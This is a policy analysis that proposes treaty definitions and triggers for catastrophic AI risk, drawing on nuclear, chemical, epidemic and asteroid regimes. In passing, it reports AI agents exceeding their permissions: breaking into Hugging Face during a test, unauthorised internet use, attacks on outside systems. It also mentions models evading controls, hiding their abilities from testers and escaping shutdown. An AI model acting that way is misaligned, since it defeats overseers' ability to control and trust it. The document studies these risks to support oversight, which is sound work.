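| Binance theft | Money floor passed around 29 October; on only if the hijacked AI tool made a material contribution | Off | On before the theft if all cybercrime counts; unmeasurable for a single model |
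| Weaknesses in cryptography | Off | Off as worded; a broader test might have switched on at an undisclosed date before 2 December | Disputed; outsiders lack the details to estimate it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Off | Almost certainly on by 28 September, but also on for the predecessor that OpenAI released | Possibly on, if the estimate includes the model's tendency to overstep |

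## When existing international bodies may act

Governments have already agreed on when an international body may act on nuclear material, chemical weapons, epidemics and asteroids. The four bodies responsible inspect, warn and report, and governments decide what to do next. None of them can close a laboratory or a power plant on its own authority.

| Danger | What gives the body a role | What it may do | Closest approach |
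|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A state holds nuclear material covered by its agreement | Inspect, and report the state to the UN Security Council | Capability-based |
| Chemical weapons | A site handles listed chemicals, or another member asks for an inspection | Inspect | Capability-based, with a ban defined by purpose |
| Epidemics | The head of the World Health Organization judges an outbreak to be an emergency | Recommend measures | Outcome-based, but early |
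| Asteroids | The chance of impact passes 1 per cent | Warn governments | Probability-based |

A treaty that let an AI body suspend a model would go further than any of these. Governments would probably want stronger proof for a suspension than for a warning, so a drafter who borrows one of these triggers should check which action it was designed for.

### Nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs material such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is hard to make but can be weighed. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker would have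 to enrich further, it is an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235.

The significant quantity is a capability threshold that an inspector can check with scales and radiation detectors, without estimating how likely the state is to build a bomb. IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain the material, but they do not judge whether it intends to. Under the wording "cannot be excluded", doubt also counts against the state. OpenAI treated doubt similarly in August, when it tightened security because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

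The IAEA's role begins well before a state has 8 kg of plutonium, the amount that counts as a significant quantity. Safeguards apply in full once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. How closely inspectors then look depends partly on the significant quantity and partly on how long the state would need to turn its material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates this time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. An AI agency could schedule its inspections in the same way, because an annual inspection would be almost useless if a developer could remove a model's safeguards in three days.

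The rule most worth copying is in the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which lets the agency's Board of Governors report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material. The Board does not have to prove diversion, so a state gains little by locking inspectors out. An AI treaty needs a similar rule because developers hold most of the evidence about their models. The IAEA also watches for repeated small diversions. Ten diversions of 0.8 kg of plutonium within one accounting period add up to a significant quantity. A yearly compute total would similarly catch a developer that splits up its training runs.

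Even a threshold set as a physical quantity can become political. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the bomb-maker. Moore estimates that adopting 4 kg would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. Its uranium figures have not changed since its first glossary in 1980. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore expect any number in it to remain after the reasons for it no longer hold, unless the treaty sets a review date.

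Training compute is the closest thing AI has to plutonium, but the compute needed for a given ability might fall by two-thirds every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. If it did, a threshold of 8 kg in 2026 would have to drop to about 0.9 kg by 2028.

An inspector can notice the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store is 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second can transfer in a little over two hours. Inspectors can use accounting to keep track of chips, but for weights they would need to examine security and access records.

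The IAEA's history also shows how states can keep nuclear material and sites out of inspections. In the early 1990s the agency discovered undeclared material at undeclared sites in countries that had accepted full safeguards, and in 1997 it adopted a model protocol giving inspectors wider access. States can still withdraw material from safeguards for military uses that their agreements permit, such as submarine reactors. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, offer the IAEA a list of facilities, and it chooses which of them to inspect. An AI treaty on the same pattern would apply fully to most countries, but not to the United States and China, the two that matter most for AI.

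### Chemical weapons

Counting material is less useful when the dangerous substance might be new, or when industry uses it every day. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore combines a broad ban with a much shorter list of specific chemicals. Under the treaty text on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. For example, a few grams of nerve agent may be enough to test gas masks, so a laboratory's stock of a tonne would be hard to justify.

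Inspectors use the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to look. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the treaty's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted poison can still be an illegal weapon.

This mattered in 2018, when attackers in England used Novichok, a nerve agent from a Soviet programme, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The treaty already banned using Novichok agents to kill somebody, but because they were not on the schedules, states had no duty to declare them or to open the sites that made them to inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia at first objected to listing Novichok but changed its position after other states agreed to add more chemicals, which Russia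 had proposed. The members adopted the changes in November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

The guidelines in OPCW (2019) also allow a chemical to go on the strictest list before anyone uses it if it poses a high risk to the treaty's aims, for instance because its structure is closely related to that of a listed agent. This test is based on capability. Entries often cover whole families of chemicals. One of the 2019 additions includes every variant with side chains of up to ten carbon atoms, so a chemist can't avoid the listing by adding an atom to a short chain.

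For AI, the equivalent would be a general ban on developing or using models for mass killing, with a list of dangerous abilities that trigger inspections. The list could also cover families of models by including any model made by retraining a listed model or training on its answers. Renaming or shrinking a model would then not remove it from the list. Such a list needs a much faster procedure than the one for Novichok, because a developer can release several generations of models in two years.

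The purpose test transfers less well. It would cover a government that trained a model to design nerve agents, but an AI developer's purpose is nearly always lawful, and the danger comes from other people's purposes or from a model doing something nobody intended. For example, OpenAI was running a safety-related test when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Quantities don't help much either. The amount of a nerve agent can indicate its purpose, but the same copy of a model can help with either a vaccine or a weapon. An inspector could still ask whether a developer's choices fit its stated purpose. For example, a company that says it is building a customer-service assistant should not need a version trained on pathogen data with its safeguards removed.

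The convention also lets any member request a surprise "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another government in public is diplomatically risky, and the accuser may be wrong. An AI body would do better to let its own staff start an inspection on stated grounds, so that no government has to make the accusation.

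### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations begin with an event rather than a list of sites to inspect, because most new diseases start in places nobody is monitoring. When something unusual happens, the state concerned assesses it and must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if at least two of four conditions hold: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, and there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. Article 6, as reproduced by the Council of the European Union, gives the state 24 hours after the assessment to do so. States must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

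The same format would suit AI incidents. July's break-in at Hugging Face was unexpected and crossed from one company's systems into another's, so suitably adapted questions would have produced two yes answers without anyone counting the damage. Theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights could be on the short list of events that a state must always report. But the 24 hours run from the state's assessment, so a government can delay its report by assessing slowly. A treaty should instead count the time from when the developer first learns of the event.

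After notification, WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, which means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. A committee of experts normally advises the Director-General first, and it can be slow to agree. The committee on Covid-19 was divided at its first meeting in January 2020, and the Director-General declared an emergency a week later.

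In 2026 the Director-General moved faster. On 17 May he declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda after consulting both governments, and he was the first Director-General to declare one before convening a committee, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo's Ituri Province as of the day before. Even this declaration therefore came after more suspected deaths than the threshold of 50 in California's SB 53.

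The declaration also did not end the outbreak. By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which names growing insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response. A declaration mainly allows WHO to recommend measures and helps it attract money and attention. An early trigger is much less useful if the body can do little once the trigger is met.

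Amendments to the regulations, in force since September 2025, add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. Global Issues' *At World Health Assembly, countries agree on efforts to boost pandemic preparedness* (2024) summarises it as a communicable disease that risks spreading widely, overwhelms health systems, causes substantial social or economic disruption and needs rapid international action. The legal text also covers a high risk that health systems will be overwhelmed, so WHO doesn't have to wait until hospitals are full. In May the Director-General found that the Ebola outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. Having two levels lets an official raise the alarm without declaring the most serious kind of emergency, and an AI body could similarly separate alarming incidents from catastrophic ones.

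Amendments to the International Health Regulations do not bind states that reject them (WHO, 2024). The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025.

The health system resembles an outcome-based definition because it responds to events that have already started, although officials act on where an event may lead. That works for diseases partly because patients go to hospitals, where doctors can take samples that laboratories in other countries can check. WHO may also use reports from sources other than the government concerned. Evidence of an AI incident is often in one company's logs, and the most capable models may never leave the company, so an AI body would depend much more on whistleblowers and on victims such as Hugging Face. It would also have less time to act than health officials, since nobody can recall published weights.

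### Asteroids

Of these four bodies, only the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) decides when to act based on a probability. IAWN is a group of observatories and orbit specialists that the United Nations recommended setting up. It issues a warning when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth.

A telescope in Chile first reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. NASA's centre, the European Space Agency's centre and NEODyS independently calculated its chance of hitting Earth, and IAWN began preparing its notice once all three agreed that the chance exceeded 1 per cent. On 29 January 2025, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3 per cent. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres wide, and an impact could have caused blast damage up to 50 km away,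 somewhere along a corridor from the eastern Pacific to South Asia.

The chance of impact rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February and then fell sharply. In its *Final Notification* (2025), IAWN put it at 0.004 per cent on 24 February and told governments that there was no significant danger for the next century.

Good estimates of this kind often rise and then fall as observations improve, which can look to people who don't work with orbits as if the astronomers had changed their minds. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line one million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if it is on that line, the chance of a hit is 1.3 per cent. Better observations might shorten the line to 410,000 km with the Earth still on it, raising the chance to 3.1 per cent. If further observations shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer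 on it, the chance drops almost to zero. According to the first notice, the figure might climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below the threshold.

Probability works for asteroids because astronomers agree on the laws of motion and share their observations, so anyone with the skill can redo the calculation. Astronomers can also check their methods against the many asteroids whose later paths they have observed. Asteroids have no owners who profit from a low estimate, and observing an asteroid doesn't change its course.

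The response is also mild enough to suit a low threshold. If the estimates are sound, about 99 out of 100 warnings issued at exactly 1 per cent will not be followed by an impact. Governments can tolerate this because a warning mostly leads to more observation. Stronger responses require a higher probability. The next formal notice for 2024 YR4 would have come at 10 per cent, which IAWN (2025) describes as the agreed threshold for planning on the ground. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that a separate group of space agencies, which plans missions to deflect asteroids, judged it too early to plan one for 2024 YR4 and kept monitoring it.

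Experts have no agreed physics of this kind for estimating AI risk. The two groups of experts in the malware study disagreed about what a test result meant, so more data would not necessarily have resolved their disagreement. The risk can also change, because a developer can give a model new tools or train it further the week after an estimate, whereas the orbit of 2024 YR4 stayed much the same while astronomers measured it.

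An AI body could still copy the procedure by naming three independent centres in advance, giving them the same evidence, and publishing a warning when enough of them put the risk above a fixed level. Requiring all three to agree would be a mistake while their methods are so rough. If each centre has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, all three will recognise it only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), but at least two will do so 90 per cent of the time. The centres would tend to make the same errors if they all relied on the developer's tests, so they would need their own access to the model. The body should also say beforehand what would end a warning, as the asteroid network does.

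### Likely harm and disastrous harm

These four systems apply because states agreed to rules about a particular danger. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a more general set of articles on preventing harm across borders. They cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm in another country, such as a factory that will probably pollute a neighbour's river. They also cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, such as a nuclear reactor that will almost certainly never melt down.

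The articles define risk by probability but set no numbers. As with the sloping limits for industrial accidents, the probability required falls as the potential harm grows. The articles don't require anyone to have been hurt, and they cover unlikely disasters, so low probability alone is not a reason for a government to refuse to discuss a pandemic caused by its company's model.

They also require the state where the activity takes place to authorise it beforehand, assess the risk, and notify any countries it might harm. A country that has reasonable grounds for concern but hasn't been notified can ask for the information and then for consultations. During consultations, it can request measures to reduce the risk, including, where appropriate, suspending the activity for a reasonable period. If the two governments can't settle a dispute within six months, either may ask for an impartial fact-finding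 commission. For a small country with no AI industry, this would be a real improvement on relying on what companies publish.

A drafter could borrow most of this, but the articles would not be enough as they stand. They are not a treaty, although some of their duties reflect customary law, which binds states without one. They apply only to harm from an activity's "physical consequences", which would include a pathogen and might include a cyberattack that shut down a hospital, but probably not October's theft from Binance. They also let a state withhold information vital to its security or to protecting industrial secrets, which could cover nearly everything an inspector would want to know about a frontier model.

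The idea of a state of origin is also hard to apply to AI. Suppose a company in one country trains a model and publishes its weights, a group in a second country removes the safeguards, and a criminal in a third uses the result to attack a fourth. The first country could have prevented the release, but it can't control the copies afterward. A treaty could put the main duty on the state where the training takes place and have that duty apply before the weights are published.

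Because "low probability" has no lower limit, this part of the definition could cover every frontier model. That is acceptable for a duty to assess and consult, but it would be far too broad for a power to suspend.

### Whether precaution already obliges states to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even without a new treaty. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could lead to irreversible harm. They accept that scientists disagree on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but say it is generally agreed to be above zero.

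The argument fits AI in one important respect, because it doesn't depend on settling the probability first, which nobody can currently do, and because extinction is irreversible. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law at NUS, summarises a related argument by the legal scholar Jon Truby. He relies on states' duties to take care and prevent transboundary harm, and calls for a UN-backed framework with agreed crisis triggers.

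The legal basis of the precautionary approach is disputed. In 1998, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether precaution was part of customary law. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting a treaty, but refused to make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe. A year later, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Governments could find support in these rulings for either regulating or not regulating.

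Treaty protection of the right to life also has gaps. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has ratified the covenant but maintains that it does not apply outside American territory, where most of the potential victims live. Supporters can reply that customary law also protects the right to life, but that case is harder to win against an unwilling government.

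Another objection, associated with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that precaution can forbid both action and inaction. If slowing AI down delayed a medicine that would have saved a million people, those deaths would be irreversible too. Defenders of precaution can answer that extinction is different in kind because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. That is a strong reason to accept some delay, but a regulator would still need another basis for deciding how much.

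A probability above zero can't be the whole test. When the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell to 1 in 26,000, the International Asteroid Warning Network told governments they could relax, although the chance was still not zero. The probability threshold for extinction should be much lower than for an asteroid that might destroy a city, but there has to be one. Otherwise, every government would be in breach of its duty all the time.

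Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty they describe falls on each state separately and would not give any international body the power to inspect a laboratory or delay a release. The argument would be more useful in the negotiations. A government that says it has no obligation to discuss limits on AI would have to explain why its general duties to prevent harm do not cover this technology, and negotiators could present a treaty as a way to carry out those duties. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, likewise treat the companies' warnings as a reason for urgent legal work between states.

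## Writing a definition that works before any harm

Negotiators of such a treaty would have many drafts to work from. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals published by researchers and campaigners since 2023. Most would regulate a model once its training uses more than a stated number of operations.

### What treaty proposals use

The proposed numbers differ by as much as a factor of 10,000. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10^21 operations, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. One chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do 10^21 in 29 days. Doing 10^25 in 100 days would take about 2,900 of those chips.

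A compute threshold is a rough kind of capability threshold, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The reasons for choosing it are mostly practical. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find the chips, governments can deny them to rule-breakers, and both can count them. These properties hold for 2,900 chips in a data centre but hardly for one chip in a university office, so the practical case for compute gets weaker as the threshold gets lower.

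Several proposals add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could develop models, and Bilge would ban everything above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues use levels of risk instead. Only a joint international laboratory could build a model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could build one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms became available. This definition is based on probability and describes what governments care about, but it doesn't specify any probabilities, so two governments could both sign it and then disagree about how to classify every model.

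Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that divides the work more sensibly. Compute would determine which models need close oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would then oversee audits of those models and of their developers' information security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. To apply the word "unacceptable" consistently, the institutes would still need a capability threshold or a risk limit.

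The most detailed text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. It would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is based on capability, but no inspector could safely test for that capability, so the draft enforces the ban by limiting training compute. States would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before they start. Anyone who broke these limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

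The draft also closes some obvious loopholes. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which has a stricter limit of 10^23 operations. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the owner of an undeclared cluster could not easily break the ban. But the owner could reach 10^22 operations, where reporting begins, in 18 days.

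An international agency could order a pause for runs in the reporting range if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Including behaviour improves on most capability thresholds, since a model like GPT-6.1 Astra can be a problem mainly because of how it acts. But a government defending its own company would contest the word "worrisome".

Campaigners for red lines want governments to agree first on what nobody may do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, supported by more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, asks for an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. In July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Guterres was still describing what "any future agreement" should be like, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. In late November, Guterres gave member states another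 year to develop a framework. A red line could forbid a use of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, or AI systems with a certain ability, such as copying themselves to other computers. Until governments choose the lines and a way to check them, the phrase "red lines" doesn't commit them to any of the three definitions.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

A compute limit of 10^24 operations is hard to justify over one of 10^23. Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving thresholds from a risk limit, which regulators or companies set first. Analysts then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the capability thresholds, which developers and regulators mostly rely on when they decide whether a model may go ahead.

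Suppose states will let one model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that one group a year tries to cause such an epidemic, and that 5 per cent of groups can complete a harmless test task without AI. Of the groups that can complete the task, only one in 1,000 would succeed in causing the epidemic, because the real work is harder and the police catch some groups. A model could then raise the share of groups able to complete the task by 10 percentage points before it reached the limit (0.10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000), so the capability threshold would be a 15 per cent success rate on the test task with the model's help.

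The same risk model shows how strong the safeguards must be. If safeguards prevent the AI model from being used in 80 per cent of attempts, the model could raise the success rate of the other 20 per cent by 50 percentage points, to 55 per cent, and still stay within the limit (0.2 × 0.50 × 1/1,000).

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting with a risk limit. A company that has already set one will find it harder to persuade itself that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. It is also more likely to act on its risk estimates. And a regulator doesn't have to commit too early to one particular safeguard, because developers can switch to any other that keeps the risk below the limit. US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds indirectly, to decide which safety measures are adequate, but regulators in few other industries do.

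In a treaty, the method would also have governments argue about probabilities earlier, when they set the thresholds and before anyone knows which company's model will be the first to cross one. An inspector would then only have to check whether teams using the model succeed 15 per cent of the time, which is a much easier question.

The main weakness is that any mistake in the risk model carries over into the threshold. If one capable group in 300 would succeed, rather than one in 1,000, the AI model should be allowed to add only 3 points instead of 10. A threshold of 15 per cent looks precise, and people who see only that number may forget how uncertain the calculation was. The threshold also goes out of date if more groups start trying. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform the thresholds without fully determining them, which is sensible but leaves room for lobbying.

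### A combined definition

A treaty can take this idea further by giving each kind of measure one job. The articles below show how, with numbers that are only illustrations:

> Article 1. A catastrophe is an event, or a connected series of events, in which an AI model materially contributes to at least 1,000 deaths, or to damage of at least $10 billion or 5 per cent of a member state's yearly output. The model need not be the main cause. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility of a catastrophe, whether or not any harm has occurred.
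>
> Article 2. The Agency shall propose capability thresholds for the Annex such that, on its best estimate, a model below all of them adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. A risk estimate alone is not grounds for a halt.
>
> Article 3. A developer shall register before its training of AI models passes 10^25 operations in any 12 months. The Agency may also register a developer after an incident under Article 6, or if its model performs as well as a registered developer's model in the Agency's tests.
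>
> Article 4. A model is restricted if two independent teams find that it meets a threshold in the Annex, or if its developer refuses them the access they need to rule this out. A threshold may concern what a model can do or how often it acts outside its instructions. The finding covers all copies of the model, working alone or together. It also covers models made by retraining it or training on its answers, until testers clear them.
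>
> Article 5. The Agency may require reports from any registered developer. If a first test suggests that a model meets a threshold, or after an incident, the Agency may inspect the developer and delay the model's release for up to 30 days. If the model is restricted and its developer has not shown that the safeguards are adequate, the Agency may halt its release, internal use or further training for up to 90 days. The Council may renew a halt by majority vote.
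>
> Article 6. A developer shall report within 48 hours of learning that someone has stolen a model's weights, or that a model has evaded its controls or attacked an outside system, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. The Agency shall then retest the model and decide within 60 days whether to propose a change to the Annex.

The harm floor appears only in Article 1, where it defines the subject. None of the Agency's powers depends on it, so the Agency can act before anyone dies, and investigators don't have to prove that AI caused any deaths.

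The risk limit in Article 2 binds the Agency, not the developers, so a government can't defend its company's model by commissioning a lower risk estimate. It can argue that a threshold is in the wrong place, but it would have to make that argument to all the members and accept that any change would apply to its rivals too.

An entry in the Annex could use the biology trial described earlier for the strong version of a capability threshold, with its success rate adjusted to fit the risk limit. An entry on behaviour might cover any model that attacks systems outside its task in more than one in 1,000 standard tests. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 tests without an attack to be 95 per cent confident that a model was below that rate. Running that many tests is practical with software, though it would be a lot for a laboratory trial.

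The compute threshold in Article 3 determines only who must register. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 800 of the chips described above running all year, and the chips would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices. The threshold therefore leaves out most universities and small companies. It would probably still include many developers with harmless models, but registering is a small burden for them.

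Under Article 6, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' unauthorised use of the internet in late May 2026, so an inspector could have heard about it some six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Matching powers to certainty

Suppose registered developers finish 40 models a year and 4 of them are dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. In an average year it catches 3.6 dangerous models, misses 0.4 and raises 3.6 false alarms. If every alarm led to a halt, half the halts would be mistakes.

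A second test by another team would remove most of these mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and the two tests' errors are independent, the Agency would halt 3.2 dangerous models a year and only 0.4 safe ones. But it would miss 0.8 dangerous models a year, twice as many as before, because a dangerous model would avoid a halt if either test failed to detect it.

The Agency could avoid some of those misses by using a more sensitive first test. The last row of the table shows the results if that test flags 98 per cent of dangerous models but also 30 per cent of safe ones.

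| Rule | Models inspected each year | Dangerous models halted | Dangerous models missed | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt after one test | None | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Inspect after one test, halt after two | 7.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The same, with a more sensitive first test | 14.7 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The third rule seems best if inspections are quick, since it catches almost as many dangerous models as the first rule and halts far fewer safe ones. But almost 11 developers of safe models would face an inspection each year, and perhaps a delay of up to 30 days. The benefit depends on the two teams' errors being independent. If a model hides its abilities from both teams in the same way, the second test adds very little, so the teams should use different tasks and methods.

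This is why Article 5 gives the Agency stronger powers as its evidence improves. Reports take little effort, so crossing the compute threshold is enough to require them. An inspection takes up the developer's time and exposes some of its secrets, so it requires a flagged model or an incident. A halt can cost billions of dollars, so the Agency can order one only if it has a confirmed finding and the developer has failed to show that its safeguards work.

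The policy group Third Way takes a similar view of domestic law. Its *Check before launch* recommends that any decision to block a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once they release it, so only a decision to delay it is reversible.

### Emergency powers in California and Washington

California may soon have a version of these powers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that Governor Newsom released on 18 November 2026, which his administration had prepared with advice from four outside experts. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use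 of AI to design its own successors.

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters report, adds that developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. They would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would help an inspector notice rapid progress inside a company. The legislature has not yet enacted any of this, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority".

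The recommendations therefore include reporting, testing and a shutdown power, but it is unclear how a bad test result would lead to a shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) objects that both California's "emergency" and the "serious and immediate danger" in the federal SAFE AI proposal depend on judgement rather than measurement. A state can rely on judgement because its courts can review it. An international agency would have more trouble, because the government it was acting against would make a different judgement.

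According to Lost Coast Outpost, the shutdown power in California's plan would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This condition would suit a treaty well because outsiders can check whether an official asked the company to act and whether it refused, even if they can't agree on how dangerous the system is.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recounts that in June 2026 the federal government effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that this followed a 24-hour scramble after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The government may have been right about the danger, but without a stated trigger a company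 can't tell what it has to fix. An order under a treaty should name the threshold, the test result and what the developer must do to end the halt.

Someone also has to carry out the shutdown order. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off an escaped AI system's electricity quickly. Officials might not know which data centre the system was running in, and in two recent cases on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. A treaty should require each registered developer to practise a shutdown in front of inspectors, perhaps once a year, and to fix whatever goes wrong.

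### Who certifies and who must prove what

The Agency can't leave certification to auditors whom the developers choose and pay. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's experts suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. A treaty body could do the same, paying the testers from a fee charged to developers and choosing two teams from different countries, neither of which is the developer's home country.

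At first there would be few teams to choose from. Scholefield and colleagues list AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China would be very unlikely to let testers drawn only from these seven places judge its companies, so the treaty would need to include Chinese testers from the start and provide training for others from countries without a large AI industry.

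Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. The certificate should therefore record only that named teams, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts, did not find that the model met a threshold. If a later team finds a better way to bring out the model's abilities, the Agency can reopen the case without implying that the original certificate was false.

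Experts disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests that would convince the public. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Putting the whole burden on the Agency would reward developers for hiding evidence, but putting it all on developers could block every new model, since nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe.

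The draft articles split the burden of proof between the Agency and the developer. To impose a halt, the Agency must first show that the model meets a threshold. The developer must then show that its safeguards are good enough, because it built them and knows them best. Both sides have a reason to act quickly, because the model becomes restricted automatically if the developer refuses access, and the delay ends after 30 days if the developer cooperates fully and the second team can't confirm the first team's finding.

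In the draft on If Anyone Builds It, a training run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as many times as it likes, subject to appeal. An overworked agency could approve a dangerous run by missing the deadline, and a politicised agency could use repeated extensions to delay a harmless run for years. It would be better to allow only one extension and require the agency to give written reasons for it.

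### Revising thresholds and ending disputes

Any number in the Annex will go out of date. Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least once a year to review their compute threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. Two months is probably too short an interval for a conference of governments but reasonable for a technical staff.

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It combines the two. The agency's Director-General can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council of 15 states approves it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the Executive Council but no veto. The council needs ten members to meet and a majority of those voting to make a decision, so as few as six states could keep a change in force. The United States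 and China might both refuse to sign a treaty that would let six other governments restrict their companies.

A compromise would be to make temporary changes easier than permanent ones. The Director-General could tighten a threshold for 30 days, and a majority could extend that to six months, but a permanent change would need two-thirds of the members, including most of those with registered developers. Loosening a threshold should always require the larger vote, because a mistake may put a dangerous model's weights on the internet permanently.

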